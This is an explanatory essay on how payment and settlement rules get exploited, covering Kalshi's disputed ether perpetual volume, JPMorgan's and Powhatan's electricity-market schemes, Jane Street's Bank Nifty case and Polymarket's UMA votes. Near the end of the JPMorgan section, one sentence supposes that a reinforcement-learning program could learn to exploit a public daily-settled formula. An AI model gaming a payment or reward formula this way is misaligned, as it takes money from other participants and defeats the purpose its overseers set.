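In September 2026 Kalshi used this mechanism to explain a strange trading record. It had launched perpetual futures after the CFTC approved them in late May, and customers traded more than $5.5 billion in the first two weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi Aims to Expand Perpetual Futures After $5.5 Billion Debut* (2026). Trading was free at first. *Kalshi's Monetization of Crypto Perpetual Futures Starts This Week* reports that Kalshi then proposed charging takers 0.026% to 0.12% of each trade and makers 0.006% to 0.05%, depending on how much they traded.

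Many professional firms did not end up paying these fees. In July, Kalshi began a temporary rebate for self-clearing members, traders that deal directly with its clearing house (the body that guarantees and settles trades) instead of going through a broker. At the end of each month, Kalshi refunds exactly the perpetual-futures fees they paid. Kalshi said its CFTC filing rules out a negative net fee on any trade, so members cannot earn money from the rebate by trading more. In August, Srinivasan (2026), in *Kalshi to offer incentive to deepen perpetual futures liquidity*, reported a Kalshi incentive meant to increase liquidity and open interest (the total value of contracts that traders hold at a given moment) among clearing members that are not brokers.

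On 19 September Benoit Dubosson, a former quantitative trader, wrote on X that Kalshi "fakes their crypto volume and I can prove it". CoinGeek's *Prediction markets behaving badly, but will regulators act?* (2026) sets out the evidence. Kalshi's ether perpetual had nearly $539 million in volume over 24 hours but only $3.1 million in open interest, a ratio of about 174 to 1. Over four days, trades of exactly $5,500 made up 48% to 58% of the volume.

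Journalists found the same pattern in Kalshi's public trade data. The Defiant's *One Size Dominates Kalshi's ETH Perp Volume* (2026) examined 120,000 trades and found that a single trade size accounted for nearly half of them and 63% of their value. CoinDesk sampled $13.5 million of ether trades and found 57% of the value in trades within $2 of $5,499, according to BigGo Finance's *Kalshi to End Volume Rewards as CFTC Reviews $5 Billion in Ether* (2026). In bitcoin perpetuals, trades of $2,500 and $5,000 made up 54%. The dollar size stayed fixed while ether's price moved, according to Pluang's *Kalshi's ether perpetual futures market faces* (2026), so traders were not simply buying a round number of contracts.

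The Wall Street Journal counted almost a million trades of nearly identical size since August, worth more than $5 billion. It reported that the CFTC was examining them before deciding whether to open an enforcement investigation (Latchem, 2026, *Trump Jr.'s Betting Pals Embroiled in $5BN Trading Feud*).

Kalshi replied on 22 September that the trades its critics had posted were genuine. It said that its systems block an account from trading with itself, and that it bans trading between partners and monitors for it. It also said that the trades were between one maker and hundreds of different takers, and that the takers were usually right about the price. Kalshi argued that a wash trade would raise volume without either side making a profit or a loss. It added that its payments to makers do not depend on volume and so give nobody a reason to fake it.

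This explains the repeated size quite well. A maker with a $5,000 minimum might post $5,500 to leave some margin, and a taker who sees an outdated price will take the whole order, because the profit grows with the size. Hundreds of independent takers would then produce trades of the same size. Kalshi's account of a single maker is harder to reconcile with the Journal's report, which identified Jump Trading and Wintermute among the market makers involved. But Kalshi was discussing the trades posted that weekend, while the Journal looked at several weeks.

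Dubosson had already responded to the claim that makers had nothing to gain. He read a Kalshi filing to mean that takers would pay a net fee of 0.003% and makers would receive 0.003%, so two cooperating members would pay nothing between them. He also cited a Bloomberg report that Jump was acquiring small stakes in Kalshi and Polymarket, which would give Jump an interest in high volume figures.

His description of the rebate differs from Kalshi's, in which each side pays zero, and the two may have had different filings in mind. Under either version, a cooperating pair pays no net fees. The ban on negative fees stops the pair from profiting through the rebate, but it does not make wash trading expensive. Dubosson's point about the stakes is weaker, because a small shareholder gains little from any rise in Kalshi's value, and having a motive does not show that Jump arranged trades with anyone.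 A former CFTC enforcement lawyer told the Journal that the conduct did not sound like normal market-making, while Kalshi's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara called it very normal for a new product.

Kalshi and the CFTC have said little since. A CFTC spokesperson would not say whether there was an investigation, and on 23 September Kalshi said that the agency had not contacted it. Five days later Kalshi filed to end its Volume Incentive Program from 13 October at the earliest, without giving a reason. The program divided a fixed pool among traders according to their share of volume, but it excluded perpetual futures. As BigGo Finance points out, the filing is therefore not evidence that Kalshi has stopped paying makers in the ether market.

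In November the CFTC warned Kalshi of coming charges, but these concern event contracts that Kalshi allegedly offered without properly notifying the agency (Wilkins, 2026, *The US Government Just Issued a Stark Warning to Kalshi*). Kalshi called the matter a "procedural error". The CFTC has apparently not published any finding on the ether trades.

### When a subsidy produces volume without wash trades

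Kalshi's explanation requires takers who profit and a maker who can afford to lose. Let *V* be the monthly volume between them, *g* the takers' average gain per dollar traded before fees, *t* and *m* the net fees per dollar for takers and makers, and *F* the maker's monthly payment. The takers' gain is the maker's loss. Takers keep trading if *g* is greater than *t*, and the maker stays if *F* covers its losses and fees, *(g + m)·V*. Both can be true only if

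*F > (t + m)·V*

The payment has to exceed all the fees on the volume it supports. Trading fees similarly limited volume on LooksRare, where they eventually used up the value of the token pool.

At the lowest fees in Kalshi's proposed schedule, *t + m* is 0.032%. A payment of $100,000 a month could then support at most about $312 million of trading, and $5 billion would require more than $1.6 million. With the rebate, *t + m* is zero and there is no limit. The fast trader in the Bank Street example gained $1.10 on a $5,500 trade. The lowest taker fee on that trade would be $1.43, so it is profitable only with the rebate. The flat payment keeps the maker in the market, while the rebate lets takers profit from very small price differences.

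The actual payments were probably larger than those in Kalshi's illustration. Spread over $5 billion of trading, $100,000 covers a loss of 11 cents per $5,500 trade. If 300 takers split the $100,000, each would earn $333 a month, which is very little for a professional trading firm. Alternatively, several makers may have shared the losses, or a maker may have accepted losses on ether because its fee covered several markets.

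The trades also had to happen very often. Half of the $539 million daily volume is about 49,000 trades of $5,500, or one every 1.8 seconds. At an annual volatility of 60%, ether's price takes roughly 22 seconds on average to move 0.05%, the distance from the midpoint of Bank Street's quotes to either quote. That is about 4,000 moves a day, so each would have to produce about 12 trades. That could happen if the maker's software kept reposting orders at an outdated price. If the maker's quotes were slightly less than 0.03% apart, one trade per move would be enough. By these rough figures, Kalshi's explanation is plausible only if the quotes were much narrower than in its example or the maker was slow to correct them.

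The low open interest is not strong evidence against Kalshi, because a market can have high volume even when few people hold positions overnight. A trader who buys at an outdated price has no reason to hold the position for long, and the maker's position shrinks whenever the price reverses and takers sell back to the maker.

If Kalshi is right, the trades were not wash trades, because risk passed between independent traders who disagreed about the price. They were still uneconomic for the maker. A customer who wanted to trade $5,000 of ether benefited from the waiting orders. But the $5 billion is a poor measure of how many such customers there were, and investors could easily mistake it for demand. Kalshi was in talks at the time to raise about $1 billion at a valuation of nearly $40 billion, and its total volume for September had already set a record.

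### What public data could settle

Kalshi's public trade data does not identify the participants, so it cannot prove or rule out wash trading. An analyst could still use it to test whether the takers had a reason to trade, by comparing the price of each $5,500 trade with ether's price on larger exchanges a few seconds later. If takers mostly bought before rises and sold before falls, that would support Kalshi's account. If the price was equally likely to move either way, the takers had no evident advantage, and Kalshi would need another explanation for why they traded so often. Order book records would also show how narrow the maker's quotes were and how quickly it updated them.

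Even a clear pattern of profitable takers would not rule out collusion. A maker can lose money to accounts that it or its partners control without the group losing anything. Kalshi's argument that wash trades produce no profit or loss applies only to the group as a whole, so it depends on the takers being independent. Kalshi and the CFTC can check who owns the accounts, but the public cannot. Kalshi could make its claim easier to test by publishing its payments to makers and each account's profits under a pseudonym.

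## Compensation formulas in electricity markets

The Kalshi dispute depends on records that outsiders cannot see, but for two older cases in electricity markets, the US regulator has published the bids, the payments and some of the traders' emails. In both cases the payment rules were public and the regulator had approved them, but they were complicated enough to leave loopholes. The traders at JPMorgan and at a small fund called Powhatan kept almost entirely to the wording of the rules, and Powhatan argued that this made its trades lawful.

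The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale power markets. Independent grid operators run many of these markets, including CAISO in California, MISO in the Midwest, and PJM in 13 states from Illinois to North Carolina. Each operator publishes a rule book, called a tariff, that sets out how it pays power plants and traders. A tariff takes effect only if FERC approves it.

### Two markets and a guarantee

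Electricity is hard to store, so a grid operator has to match supply to demand continuously. Most of the planning happens in the day-ahead market, where power plants submit prices for each hour of the next day and the operator's software picks the cheapest combination that will meet expected demand. The real-time market runs shortly before delivery and corrects for whatever has changed. A plant that sold 200 megawatt-hours (MWh) the day before, enough to supply roughly 160,000 American homes for an hour, can produce all of it or buy some back at the real-time price and let another plant produce that share.

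Large power plants have a minimum output as well as a maximum. Each of the two units at the centre of the JPMorgan case could reliably produce between 91 and about 225 MWh an hour. Running at the minimum can lose money when prices are low, even if the grid operator needs the plant to be on. Grid operators therefore guarantee a make-whole payment, which covers the shortfall when a plant's market revenue is less than its bid. If the plant bid $50 per MWh and the market price is $30, the operator adds $20 per MWh.

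CAISO calculated this payment from the plant's bid, not its actual fuel bill. CAISO's tariff let a plant bid up to twice its estimated cost for the minimum output.

### JPMorgan's bids in California

When JPMorgan bought the failing bank Bear Stearns in 2008, it acquired contracts to run several gas-fired plants in southern California, at a rent of about $170 million a year. The plants dated from the 1950s and 1960s and usually cost more to run than the market price of $30 to $35 per MWh. The utility Southern California Edison controlled all of them under subleases through 2010, and the first four returned to JPMorgan in January 2011. To learn the market before then, JPMorgan rented two more units, at Huntington Beach, from January 2010. CAISO's software rarely selected them, and they lost money for eight months.

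On 8 September 2010 the bank changed its bids. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes twelve bidding strategies and labels this one Strategy A. For one unit in one hour, it worked as follows:

1. JPMorgan priced the first 91 MWh at $8,199, or about $90 each. This was twice the estimated cost and the most that CAISO allowed.
2. It priced every MWh above 91 at minus $30, the lowest price CAISO allowed. In effect, it offered to pay CAISO to take them.
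3. The software weighed the whole package. The full 225 MWh would cost $8,199 minus 134 × $30, which is $4,179, or about $18.60 per MWh. That was below the market price, so the software selected the plant. JPMorgan did not actually pay the $30, because every seller receives the market price even if it bid less.
4. In the real-time market, the bank offered to buy back everything above 91 MWh for about 120% of the day-ahead price. The offer was usually just above the real-time price, so CAISO often accepted it, and the plant ran at its minimum.

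The plant had been selected for its cheap electricity but then delivered only the expensive part. The buyback also changed the make-whole payment. CAISO's formula included a factor that ranged from 1, if a plant produced everything it had sold day-ahead above its minimum, to 0, if it produced none of it. At 0, the minus-$30 bids, which would otherwise have reduced the payment, had little effect on it. The bank could also keep its market revenue for the first 91 MWh on top of the full $8,199, although a make-whole payment is supposed to cover only a shortfall. An offer well above 120% would have made the buyback more certain, but it could have reduced the payment.

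The result for one unit on 22 September 2010 was:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Day-ahead sales | $143,930 |
| Real-time buyback | −$71,968 |
| Gas and operating costs | −$106,567 |
| **Result at market prices** | **−$34,605** |
| Make-whole payment | $159,987 |
| **Profit before rent** | **$125,382** |

After the buyback, CAISO had paid about $232,000 for the day, more than twice what the unit cost to run. By 10 March 2011 the two units had lost $7.6 million at market prices and collected $34.6 million in make-whole payments, for a profit of about $27 million before rent.

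In October 2010 the traders sent executives a "blue sky" estimate that similar bids could earn $1.5 billion to $2 billion by 2018, after rent, if they kept working on all the plants. The bank would have owed more than $1.5 billion in rent and other fixed costs over that time even with no revenue.

### A new rule, then a new bid

CAISO's market monitor, the department that watches for abuse, questioned the traders by phone in March and April 2011. They said that they wanted CAISO to select the units and that they were responding to the real-time market, but they did not mention make-whole payments. On 25 March, six and a half months after the first of these bids, CAISO asked FERC to change the formula.

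JPMorgan was soon using other methods. One of them, used from April to June 2011, exploited the fact that the software handled one day at a time. The bank bid minus $30 per MWh for the last hours of the evening, so the software scheduled the plants to run at high output until midnight. For the next day, the bank bid $999 per MWh from midnight to 2 a.m. A steam plant can't slow down instantly, so CAISO had to keep buying while output fell, paying $999 per MWh for electricity with a market price of about $12. Over eleven weeks the bank received about $26 million in make-whole payments.

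At a plant in Michigan, the traders changed a physical limit as well as a price. After MISO had committed to running the plant for the last four hours of a Sunday, the traders raised its minimum run time from four hours to 20 and its price for most of Monday to $1,000. MISO's software would have kept the plant on for another 16 hours, and MISO would have paid about $2.5 million, compared with $123,000 for gas, but a human operator intervened. In this case alone, FERC found that the bank had broken a specific tariff rule, because the plant did not need to run for 20 hours. The bank's compliance staff had said so in an email the day before.

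The operators made four emergency requests for rule changes in 2011 and 2012. They asked for each change to apply from the day of the request, so that the bank could not keep collecting payments while FERC considered it. CAISO also asked for a fifth change on a faster schedule than usual. FERC approved all five, but each closed only some of the loopholes. In 2012 the bank again exploited the midnight boundary, using plants that had a minimum run time of 24 hours. Low bids for the last three hours of one day often led CAISO's software to run a plant for 21 hours of the next, at twice its estimated cost. By FERC's count, JPMorgan began ten of the twelve strategies while the agency's staff were investigating.

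JPMorgan settled in July 2013. It paid a penalty of $285 million and gave up $125 million in alleged profits, nearly all of the latter for the benefit of California's electricity customers. The bank admitted the facts about its bids and the payments they produced, but neither admitted nor denied any violations.

Apart from the run-time change, FERC's case did not depend on a tariff violation. The prices were within permitted limits. FERC said that the bids "falsely appeared economic" to the software, and that conduct can deceive without a false statement. It had adopted its anti-manipulation rule after schemes by the energy company Enron in California, and it argued that no list of banned practices could have covered every future scheme.

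### A credit for reserving power lines

The Powhatan case began with a surplus from PJM's charges for transmission losses. Power lines lose some electricity as heat, and the losses grow faster than the flow. PJM charged buyers as if every MWh caused as much loss as the last one sent, which is more than the average, so it collected more than the losses cost. If losses rise with the square of the flow, for example, the charge brings in twice their cost.

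PJM had to give the surplus back. FERC ruled out refunding buyers according to what they had paid for losses, because that would have undone the pricing. In September 2009 it approved a formula that divided the surplus each hour in proportion to MWh. The formula counted electricity delivered to customers and exports. It also counted up-to-congestion trades, a type of financial bet, if the trader had paid for transmission.

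An up-to-congestion trade is a bet on the difference in price between two places on the grid, which grows when the lines between them are congested. The trader pays the day-ahead difference and receives the real-time difference. If electricity costs $10 more at B than at A in the day-ahead market and $16 more in real time, a trade from A to B earns $6 per MWh. The name comes from the bid, which states the most the trader will pay for the day-ahead difference, up to a limit of $50. FERC allowed financial traders to make these bets because the bets could bring day-ahead and real-time prices closer together. The trades don't require any electricity to move, but PJM required traders to reserve space on the power lines until September 2010.

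The formula therefore paid traders for reserving lines they did not use. A group of power producers had warned FERC in December 2007 about a strategy much like the one traders later used.

### Moving electricity around in a circle

Houlian "Alan" Chen, a power engineer who had worked at Enron and Merrill Lynch, made these bets through a one-person fund called HEEP. He also placed larger versions of the same trades for a group of investors that included the brothers Kevin and Richard Gates. In October 2009 he noticed the new credit on his statement. His November trades for the investors lost about $30,000, but retroactive credits turned the loss into a gain of more than $400,000.

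From February 2010 Chen traded to collect the credit. At first he combined a trade from A to B with one from B to C, choosing A and C because they were close together and usually had almost the same price. On 30 May, two days after he began trading for the investors' new fund, Powhatan, the prices at A and C diverged, and he lost more than $176,000 in three hours. From 1 June he instead paired each trade from A to B with an equal one from B to A.

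The table shows one such pair in a peak hour. B is PJM's boundary with MISO. The price differences are invented, but the fees and the credit come from FERC's *Order to Show Cause and Notice of Proposed Penalty* (2014).

| Per MWh | A to B (export) | B to A (import) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead difference | −$10.00 | $10.00 | $0 |
| Real-time difference | $16.00 | −$16.00 | $0 |
| Transmission fee | $0 | −$0.67 | −$0.67 |
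| Other PJM charges | −$0.21 | −$0.21 | −$0.42 |
| Line-loss credit | $0 | $1.85 | $1.85 |
| **Result** | **$5.79** | **−$5.03** | **$0.76** |

The $16 doesn't affect the pair's combined result, because one trade gains what the other loses. PJM charged no transmission fee on exports to MISO, so under the formula only the import earned a credit. Outside peak hours the credit averaged about $0.67, and at that level the same pair would have lost $0.42. Chen therefore needed to predict when the credit would exceed his costs. He had worked out that this would happen in hot summers and cold winters, when the lines carry more electricity.

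He traded 16.6 million MWh this way over nine weeks and collected about $10.1 million in credits. FERC put the profit at $4.7 million, or about 57 cents per pair. The one remaining price risk was that PJM might accept one trade and reject the other, which did not happen in roughly 12,000 round trips. Kevin Gates later described the method in an email as making money "by moving electricity around in a circle".

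The credits came out of other companies' shares, costing Appalachian Power about $1.45 million and Dominion Virginia Power $1.15 million. Chen's contract required him to trade 20 MWh for Powhatan for every one he traded through HEEP, so in July he began trading through another company, CU Fund, without telling his partners.

### Who noticed

Transmission reservations in PJM were public, so other traders could see Chen's and work out what he was doing. A few copied him. City Power, a small Florida trading firm, began its own round trips on 4 July, after its owner discovered that a competitor was trading "both sides". FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2015) describes how the firm then found two simpler versions, both of which a ban on equal and opposite trades would have missed. PJM had separate import and export prices for its southern boundary, and City Power first traded between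 two that were always equal, so a single trade carried no price risk. One partner worried about how this would look to the market monitor. After eight days, the firm switched to two points with slightly different prices, which the owner said had "nothing fishy" about them.

FERC assessed penalties of $14 million against City Power and $1 million against its owner, and ordered them to give up $1.28 million. The case also covered false statements to investigators about the firm's instant messages, which contained much of the evidence.

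Two companies complained to PJM on 23 and 28 July about unusual reservations that were using up the available transmission. On 2 August PJM's independent market monitor phoned Chen, who agreed to stop. In September PJM ended the requirement to reserve transmission for these trades, which also ended the credit.

Chen's scheme lasted about two months, while CAISO took more than six months to request its first rule change against JPMorgan. One likely reason is that Chen was using up something his competitors wanted. JPMorgan's competitors could not see its bids, and the cost of its make-whole payments was spread over many customers' bills.

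### The loophole defence

In May 2015 FERC ordered the following payments:

| | Penalty | Profit to give up, before interest |
|---|---|---|
| Powhatan | $16,800,000 | $3,465,108 |
| CU Fund | $10,080,000 | $1,080,576 |
| HEEP | $1,920,000 | $173,100 |
| Chen | $1,000,000 | – |

They did not pay, so FERC asked a federal court in Virginia to enforce the order. FERC's *Petition for an Order Affirming the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's May 29* (2015) includes the order, the agency's reasoning and its account of the defence.

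Powhatan argued that using a loophole is neither fraudulent nor illegal, and that traders who do so help the authorities by exposing bad rules. The tariff did not prohibit round trips, and PJM could see every trade. The defendants said they had told no lies and had only responded to a price incentive. FERC replied that conduct can be fraudulent without breaking a tariff rule. Chen had submitted the two halves of each pair separately, so each looked like an ordinary bet on prices. Financial traders were allowed to make such bets in order to bring day-ahead and real-time prices closer together, but Chen's pairs could not do that.

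The traders also said they lacked fair notice that such trades were illegal. FERC answered that in 2003 it had called wash trades inherently fraudulent. Its enforcement staff added that the agency had condemned Enron's "Death Star" scheme, in which traders scheduled electricity in a circle to collect payments for relieving congestion. Powhatan argued that the schemes differed because California's operator could see only part of Enron's circle, while PJM could see all of Chen's trades. This is a fair point about concealment, but the two schemes collected money in much the same way.

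Powhatan's comparison with wind farms is harder to dismiss. Wind farms sometimes bid below zero because they receive a tax credit for every MWh they generate, and Powhatan said that FERC had never called this fraud. But a wind farm that loses money on a sale still produces the electricity that the tax credit is meant to encourage. FERC had justified the line-loss credit as a return to those who help pay for the grid, and Chen did pay transmission fees. But he received more in credits than he paid in fees, so other users of the grid were in effect paying him.

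The traders' emails show that they doubted the money would last. In March 2010 Chen worried that PJM might take back the credits, and Kevin Gates suggested that he ask a law firm, FERC or PJM, but nobody did. Gates wrote to his brother that if PJM took back the credits, "we'd bankrupt our company and not pay PJM". But a trader can fear having to refund money without knowing that a trade is illegal, and FERC had approved the formula despite the warning from power producers. Another trader wrote that most people in this market had regarded the practice as "rank manipulation" and stayed away. His account is better evidence of what a trader could have known, although he wrote it after PJM had stepped in.

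The defendants also explained the trades by saying that Chen had hoped PJM would reject one half of a pair, leaving him with a bet that might pay off hugely. FERC dismissed this as an afterthought. No email from the time mentions such a plan, and Chen had testified that he chose his trades to make a rejection less likely.

Chen settled in 2021 without a penalty, eleven years after the trades, and Powhatan went bankrupt. Because Chen settled before a trial, no court decided whether he had received fair notice.

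### Features that recur elsewhere

JPMorgan profited from a mismatch between two rules. CAISO's software chose plants by the cost of the whole package, while the make-whole formula paid for the part they delivered. Gu and Lee found a similar gap between two brokers' price lists, and Binance's customers found one between free trading and the volume count for VIP levels. In each case, either rule could have seemed reasonable on its own.

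Both electricity formulas also relied on a number that the claimant could choose. JPMorgan set its own "cost" up to a limit, and Chen decided how many MWh to reserve. Similarly, self-traders on LooksRare set the price of the NFTs they sold to themselves, and the reward rose with that price. A limit helps only if it is close to the true value. CAISO's limit was twice the estimated cost, which left plenty of room for profit.

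A guarantee against losses removes the usual penalty for a bad trade. JPMorgan could lose money at market prices every day and still profit overall, like the subsidised market maker in Kalshi's example.

PJM's credit resembled the LooksRare token pool because it divided a sum of money by volume, which shifted money from other participants to the trader with the most empty volume. On LooksRare, self-traders eventually diluted the reward until it barely covered their fees. But even Chen's trades probably diluted PJM's credit only slightly, because the pool also counted the electricity used by much of a region of 61 million people. A shortage of transmission to reserve was therefore more likely to limit his trading than a fall in profit.

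Participants who know exactly when a commitment or measurement will happen can also exploit it by acting differently just afterwards. CAISO's software made its commitments for Monday evening before processing the bids for Tuesday morning, and Gemini's liquidity program records the order book at a fixed moment in each minute.

Besides the tariff, JPMorgan had daily reports from CAISO and MISO showing which of its bids they had accepted and at what price. FERC found that by testing its strategies against these reports, the bank could usually predict how the operators' software would respond. A program trained by reinforcement learning would get the same kind of feedback from a public formula that is settled daily.

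## Settlement prices and rulings on outcomes

JPMorgan and Chen profited from side payments for generating power or reserving power lines. A trader who can change the input to a settlement rule doesn't need side payments, because the change raises the payout on the trader's whole position. That input may be a market price, a physical measurement or someone's ruling on what happened.

### When moving the number pays

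Suppose a trader holds contracts on 1 million bushels of wheat, and the contracts pay according to the closing price on a small exchange. Just before the close, the trader buys 50,000 bushels, which pushes the price up steadily by 4 cents. The contracts now pay $40,000 more. The trader paid an average of 2 cents a bushel too much and loses $1,000 on the wheat if the price then falls back. After $500 in fees, the profit is $38,500.

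If the position is *N*, the shift in the settlement price is *s* and the cost of causing it is *C*, the push is profitable when

*N·s − C > 0*

A deeper market shrinks the trader's profit but, before fees, doesn't turn it into a loss. If each unit bought raises the price by *k*, which is smaller in a deeper market, buying *q* units raises it by *kq* and costs *kq²/2* in overpayment. The profit before fees is *kq(N − q/2)*, which is positive whenever the trader buys less than twice the position. With a fee of *f* per unit, even the first unit loses money unless *kN* exceeds *f*. The calculation assumes that the trader can sell the wheat without pushing the price below its starting point, so real costs are higher.

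Yes-or-no contracts can be even more sensitive. Suppose a Yes contract pays $1 if Chicago gets more than ten centimetres of snow. If the official gauge has recorded exactly ten, one more millimetre is worth $100,000 to someone with 100,000 Yes contracts.

### Jane Street on expiry days

The largest recent dispute over a settlement price concerns Jane Street, a US trading firm, and India's Bank Nifty index, which tracks 12 bank stocks. Options on the index expired weekly and settled at the stocks' volume-weighted average price over the last 30 minutes of trading. A put gains value when the index falls, and a call, the right to buy, gains when it rises. On 17 January 2024, an expiry day, options trading was 353 times as large as trading in the stocks, after converting the options to equivalent amounts of stock. A trader could therefore build an options position far larger than the trades needed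 to move the index.

India's securities regulator, SEBI, accused Jane Street of doing this in an interim order on 3 July 2025, before the firm had a hearing. The National Stock Exchange of India published the order, which includes trading data, as *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). On 17 January the index opened 3.2% lower after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. By 11:47 Jane Street had bought $527 million of bank stocks and futures, accounting for 16% to 25% of trading in most of the stocks. Meanwhile it bet against the index by buying puts and selling calls, which was equivalent to selling $3.9 billion of the index. In the afternoon it sold the stocks and futures, and the index closed 2.4% below its high for the day.

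SEBI alleged that the morning purchases made puts artificially cheap and calls artificially expensive, and that the afternoon sales pushed the index down. It found this pattern on 15 days. On three other days, including 10 July 2024, it alleged that Jane Street already held a large options position and sold heavily in the last hour to lower the settlement price. The table converts SEBI's figures at 83 rupees to the dollar.

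| | 17 January 2024 | 10 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks and futures bought | $527 million | – |
| Stocks and futures sold | $647 million | $337 million |
| Bet against the index | $3.9 billion added by 11:47 | $5.3 billion at the close |
| Profit on options | $88.5 million | $27.2 million |

The January trades in stocks and futures lost $7.4 million. In July, each 0.1% drop in the settlement price would have added about $5.3 million to the value of the options position. Selling all $337 million of stocks and futures at prices 0.1% too low would have cost about $340,000, so lowering the settlement price even very slightly would have satisfied the profit condition.

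Over the 18 days, Jane Street made ₹44.7 billion on Bank Nifty options and lost ₹2 billion on the underlying stocks and futures. The contrast is partly due to how SEBI picked the days, starting from the firm's 30 most profitable. SEBI ordered the firm to deposit ₹48.4 billion, about $567 million at the time. That sum also covers three days in May 2025, when SEBI alleges that Jane Street traded in a similar way in the broader Nifty 50 index despite a warning from the exchange in February. The sum includes the entire options profit on those days, even what the firm would have earned without moving prices.

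The order also describes a loophole in a separate Indian rule that bars foreign portfolio investors from buying and selling the same shares within a day. Jane Street made those trades through a company it had set up in India, while its foreign companies held large positions in futures and options. SEBI acknowledged that this arrangement did not specifically break the rule.

### The arbitrage defence

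Jane Street told its employees that the trades were "basic index arbitrage", according to Tiwari and Modak's *Jane Street calls Sebi order 'fundamentally mistaken' over allegations*. An arbitrageur buys something where it is cheap and sells it where it is expensive. Risk.net's *More than arb* reports that on the morning of 17 January, option prices implied an index more than 500 points, or 1.1%, above the value of the stocks. An arbitrageur would have exploited this gap by buying the stocks and betting against the index with options, as Jane Street did. Buying the stocks also tends to close the gap. The index rose by about 600 points in the first eight minutes, roughly what one would expect if the stocks were catching up with the options.

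Arbitrage explains only a small part of the position. The stocks and futures could offset at most $527 million of the $3.9 billion bet, and a 1.1% gap on that amount is worth about $5.8 million, while the options profit was $88.5 million. Risk.net's source said that Jane Street was also running other strategies, some of them based on signals that prices would fall. Those strategies could explain the mismatch without any plan to move the index. SEBI treated the group as a single trader that knew it would soon sell the stocks it was buying.

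An arbitrageur no longer needs the stocks once the options expire, so the afternoon sales are also less suspicious than they look. BasisPoint Insight's *Expiry Day Turmoil Shows Jane Street Was Never the Only Problem* describes a similar rise and fall in the Nifty 50 on 31 July 2025, after Jane Street had stopped trading in India. Other arbitrageurs may have caused this by buying and then selling their hedges, but only the exchanges and SEBI have the data to check.

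SEBI's measure of price impact is weak evidence of how far Jane Street moved the index. SEBI added up the differences between the price of each Jane Street trade and the price of the trade before it. On the morning of 17 January, these differences totalled a rise of 49,048 index points, against a fall of 49,194 from everyone else's trades. Jane Street's total was larger than the index itself, which stood at about 46,600. A buyer who repeatedly accepts the best offer to sell adds part of the spread to this total each time, even if the next seller immediately brings the price back down. The figures show that Jane Street bought aggressively, but not what the index would have done without its trades.

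SEBI's order says that the index fell sharply towards the close on 10 July 2024, but its own tables show that eight of the 11 bank-stock futures rose while Jane Street was selling them. Adding the firm's measured impact to everyone else's gives a net rise of about 74 points. Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reports that the firm's lawyer likewise told the Securities Appellate Tribunal in October 2026 that index stocks rose when Jane Street sold. The index might still have risen further without the sales, so the settlement price could have been artificially low even though it did not fall.

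### Where the Indian case stands

Jane Street deposited the money on 14 July 2025, and SEBI lifted the trading ban a week later, according to ECGI (2025), a corporate governance research network. The firm had not resumed trading in India by October 2026. Jane Street's appeal to the tribunal concerns access to documents and does not challenge the interim order itself, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026). SEBI was still investigating and had not issued formal charges. SEBI's lawyer said Jane Street had never replied to the order and was using document requests to delay the case.

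Jane Street has asked for order records that show who was on the other side of its trades. SEBI calls the records irrelevant because it does not allege collusion. The firm also says that surveillance reports by the exchange and SEBI in late 2024 found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). Those reports covered January 2023 to April 2024, which includes the January trades but not the July ones. The tribunal heard the arguments and reserved its decision on 21 October (Business Standard, *Jane Street appeal*, 2026).

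In a similar case, SEBI has accused two smaller, related firms of distorting futures prices to profit on options in less liquid stocks (The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026)). US courts have sided with traders accused of moving a price that determined their payout, in cases about the trading firm DRW and the crypto platform Mango Markets.

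### How Polymarket decides an outcome

A prediction-market contract pays according to the outcome of an event, so moving its market price does not change the payout. Fortune (2024) reported that one French trader put about $28 million into Polymarket's contracts before the 2024 US presidential election and shifted the odds towards Donald Trump, but the trader still needed Trump to win. A trader who wants to change the payout has to change either the event or the ruling on it.

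On its original crypto platform, Polymarket leaves most of these rulings to UMA, a blockchain system whose token holders settle disputes about facts. The usual procedure is:

1. After the event, someone proposes an outcome and puts up a deposit, typically $750.
2. Anyone can dispute the proposal within about two hours by putting up an equal deposit. If nobody does, the proposed outcome becomes final.
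3. After a first dispute, the question is normally opened to a new proposal. A second dispute sends it to a vote.
4. Holders who have locked up UMA tokens vote in proportion to their holdings. They first submit their votes in encrypted form and reveal them later, so that nobody can simply copy the others.
5. Voters who side with the majority earn rewards, and those who vote against it lose a small part of their tokens.

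Most proposals are never disputed, so settlement is usually quick and cheap. The weakness is in the final vote, which rewards agreement with other voters because the system has no independent record of the truth. A voter who expects the others to vote honestly does best by voting honestly, but one who expects a large holder to push through a false answer does better by voting for it too. Voters may also hold contracts that depend on the ruling.

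### The Ukraine minerals contract

In March 2025 this weakness appeared in a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Trump before April. About $7 million had been traded on the question. No deal had been signed, and shortly before the ruling the Yes contracts cost around 9 cents. UMA's voters nevertheless ruled Yes, so each contract paid $1. (The two countries signed a deal on 30 April, too late for the contract.)

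Critics traced about 5 million of the tokens voted, a quarter of the total, to one large holder using three accounts. Other holders must have voted the same way to form a majority, either because they read the rules differently or because they expected that side to win. The votes alone do not show whether the large holder owned any Yes contracts. Polymarket said the ruling contradicted its own clarification of the rules but refused refunds, saying the market had not failed.

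The profit condition also applies to votes. Someone who bought 1 million Yes contracts at 9 cents would have paid $90,000 and gained $910,000 from a false ruling. Five million tokens would have cost perhaps $6 million at the time, but a voter can keep or resell them, so the cost is only the fall in the token's value, plus any penalty if the vote fails. A 5% fall would cost $300,000. However, an attacker would struggle to buy a million contracts in such a small market without raising the price.

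In August 2025, UMA began allowing only approved participants to propose outcomes for Polymarket questions. This reduces careless or premature proposals, but token holders still vote on the disputed ones.

### Kalshi's rulings

Kalshi settles contracts itself. For each contract, it writes rules that specify the source of the answer, such as the National Weather Service's daily report for a city's temperature, and files them with the CFTC. Its staff then apply the rules. Nobody can buy votes in this system, but customers depend on the judgment of a company that earns fees from their trades.

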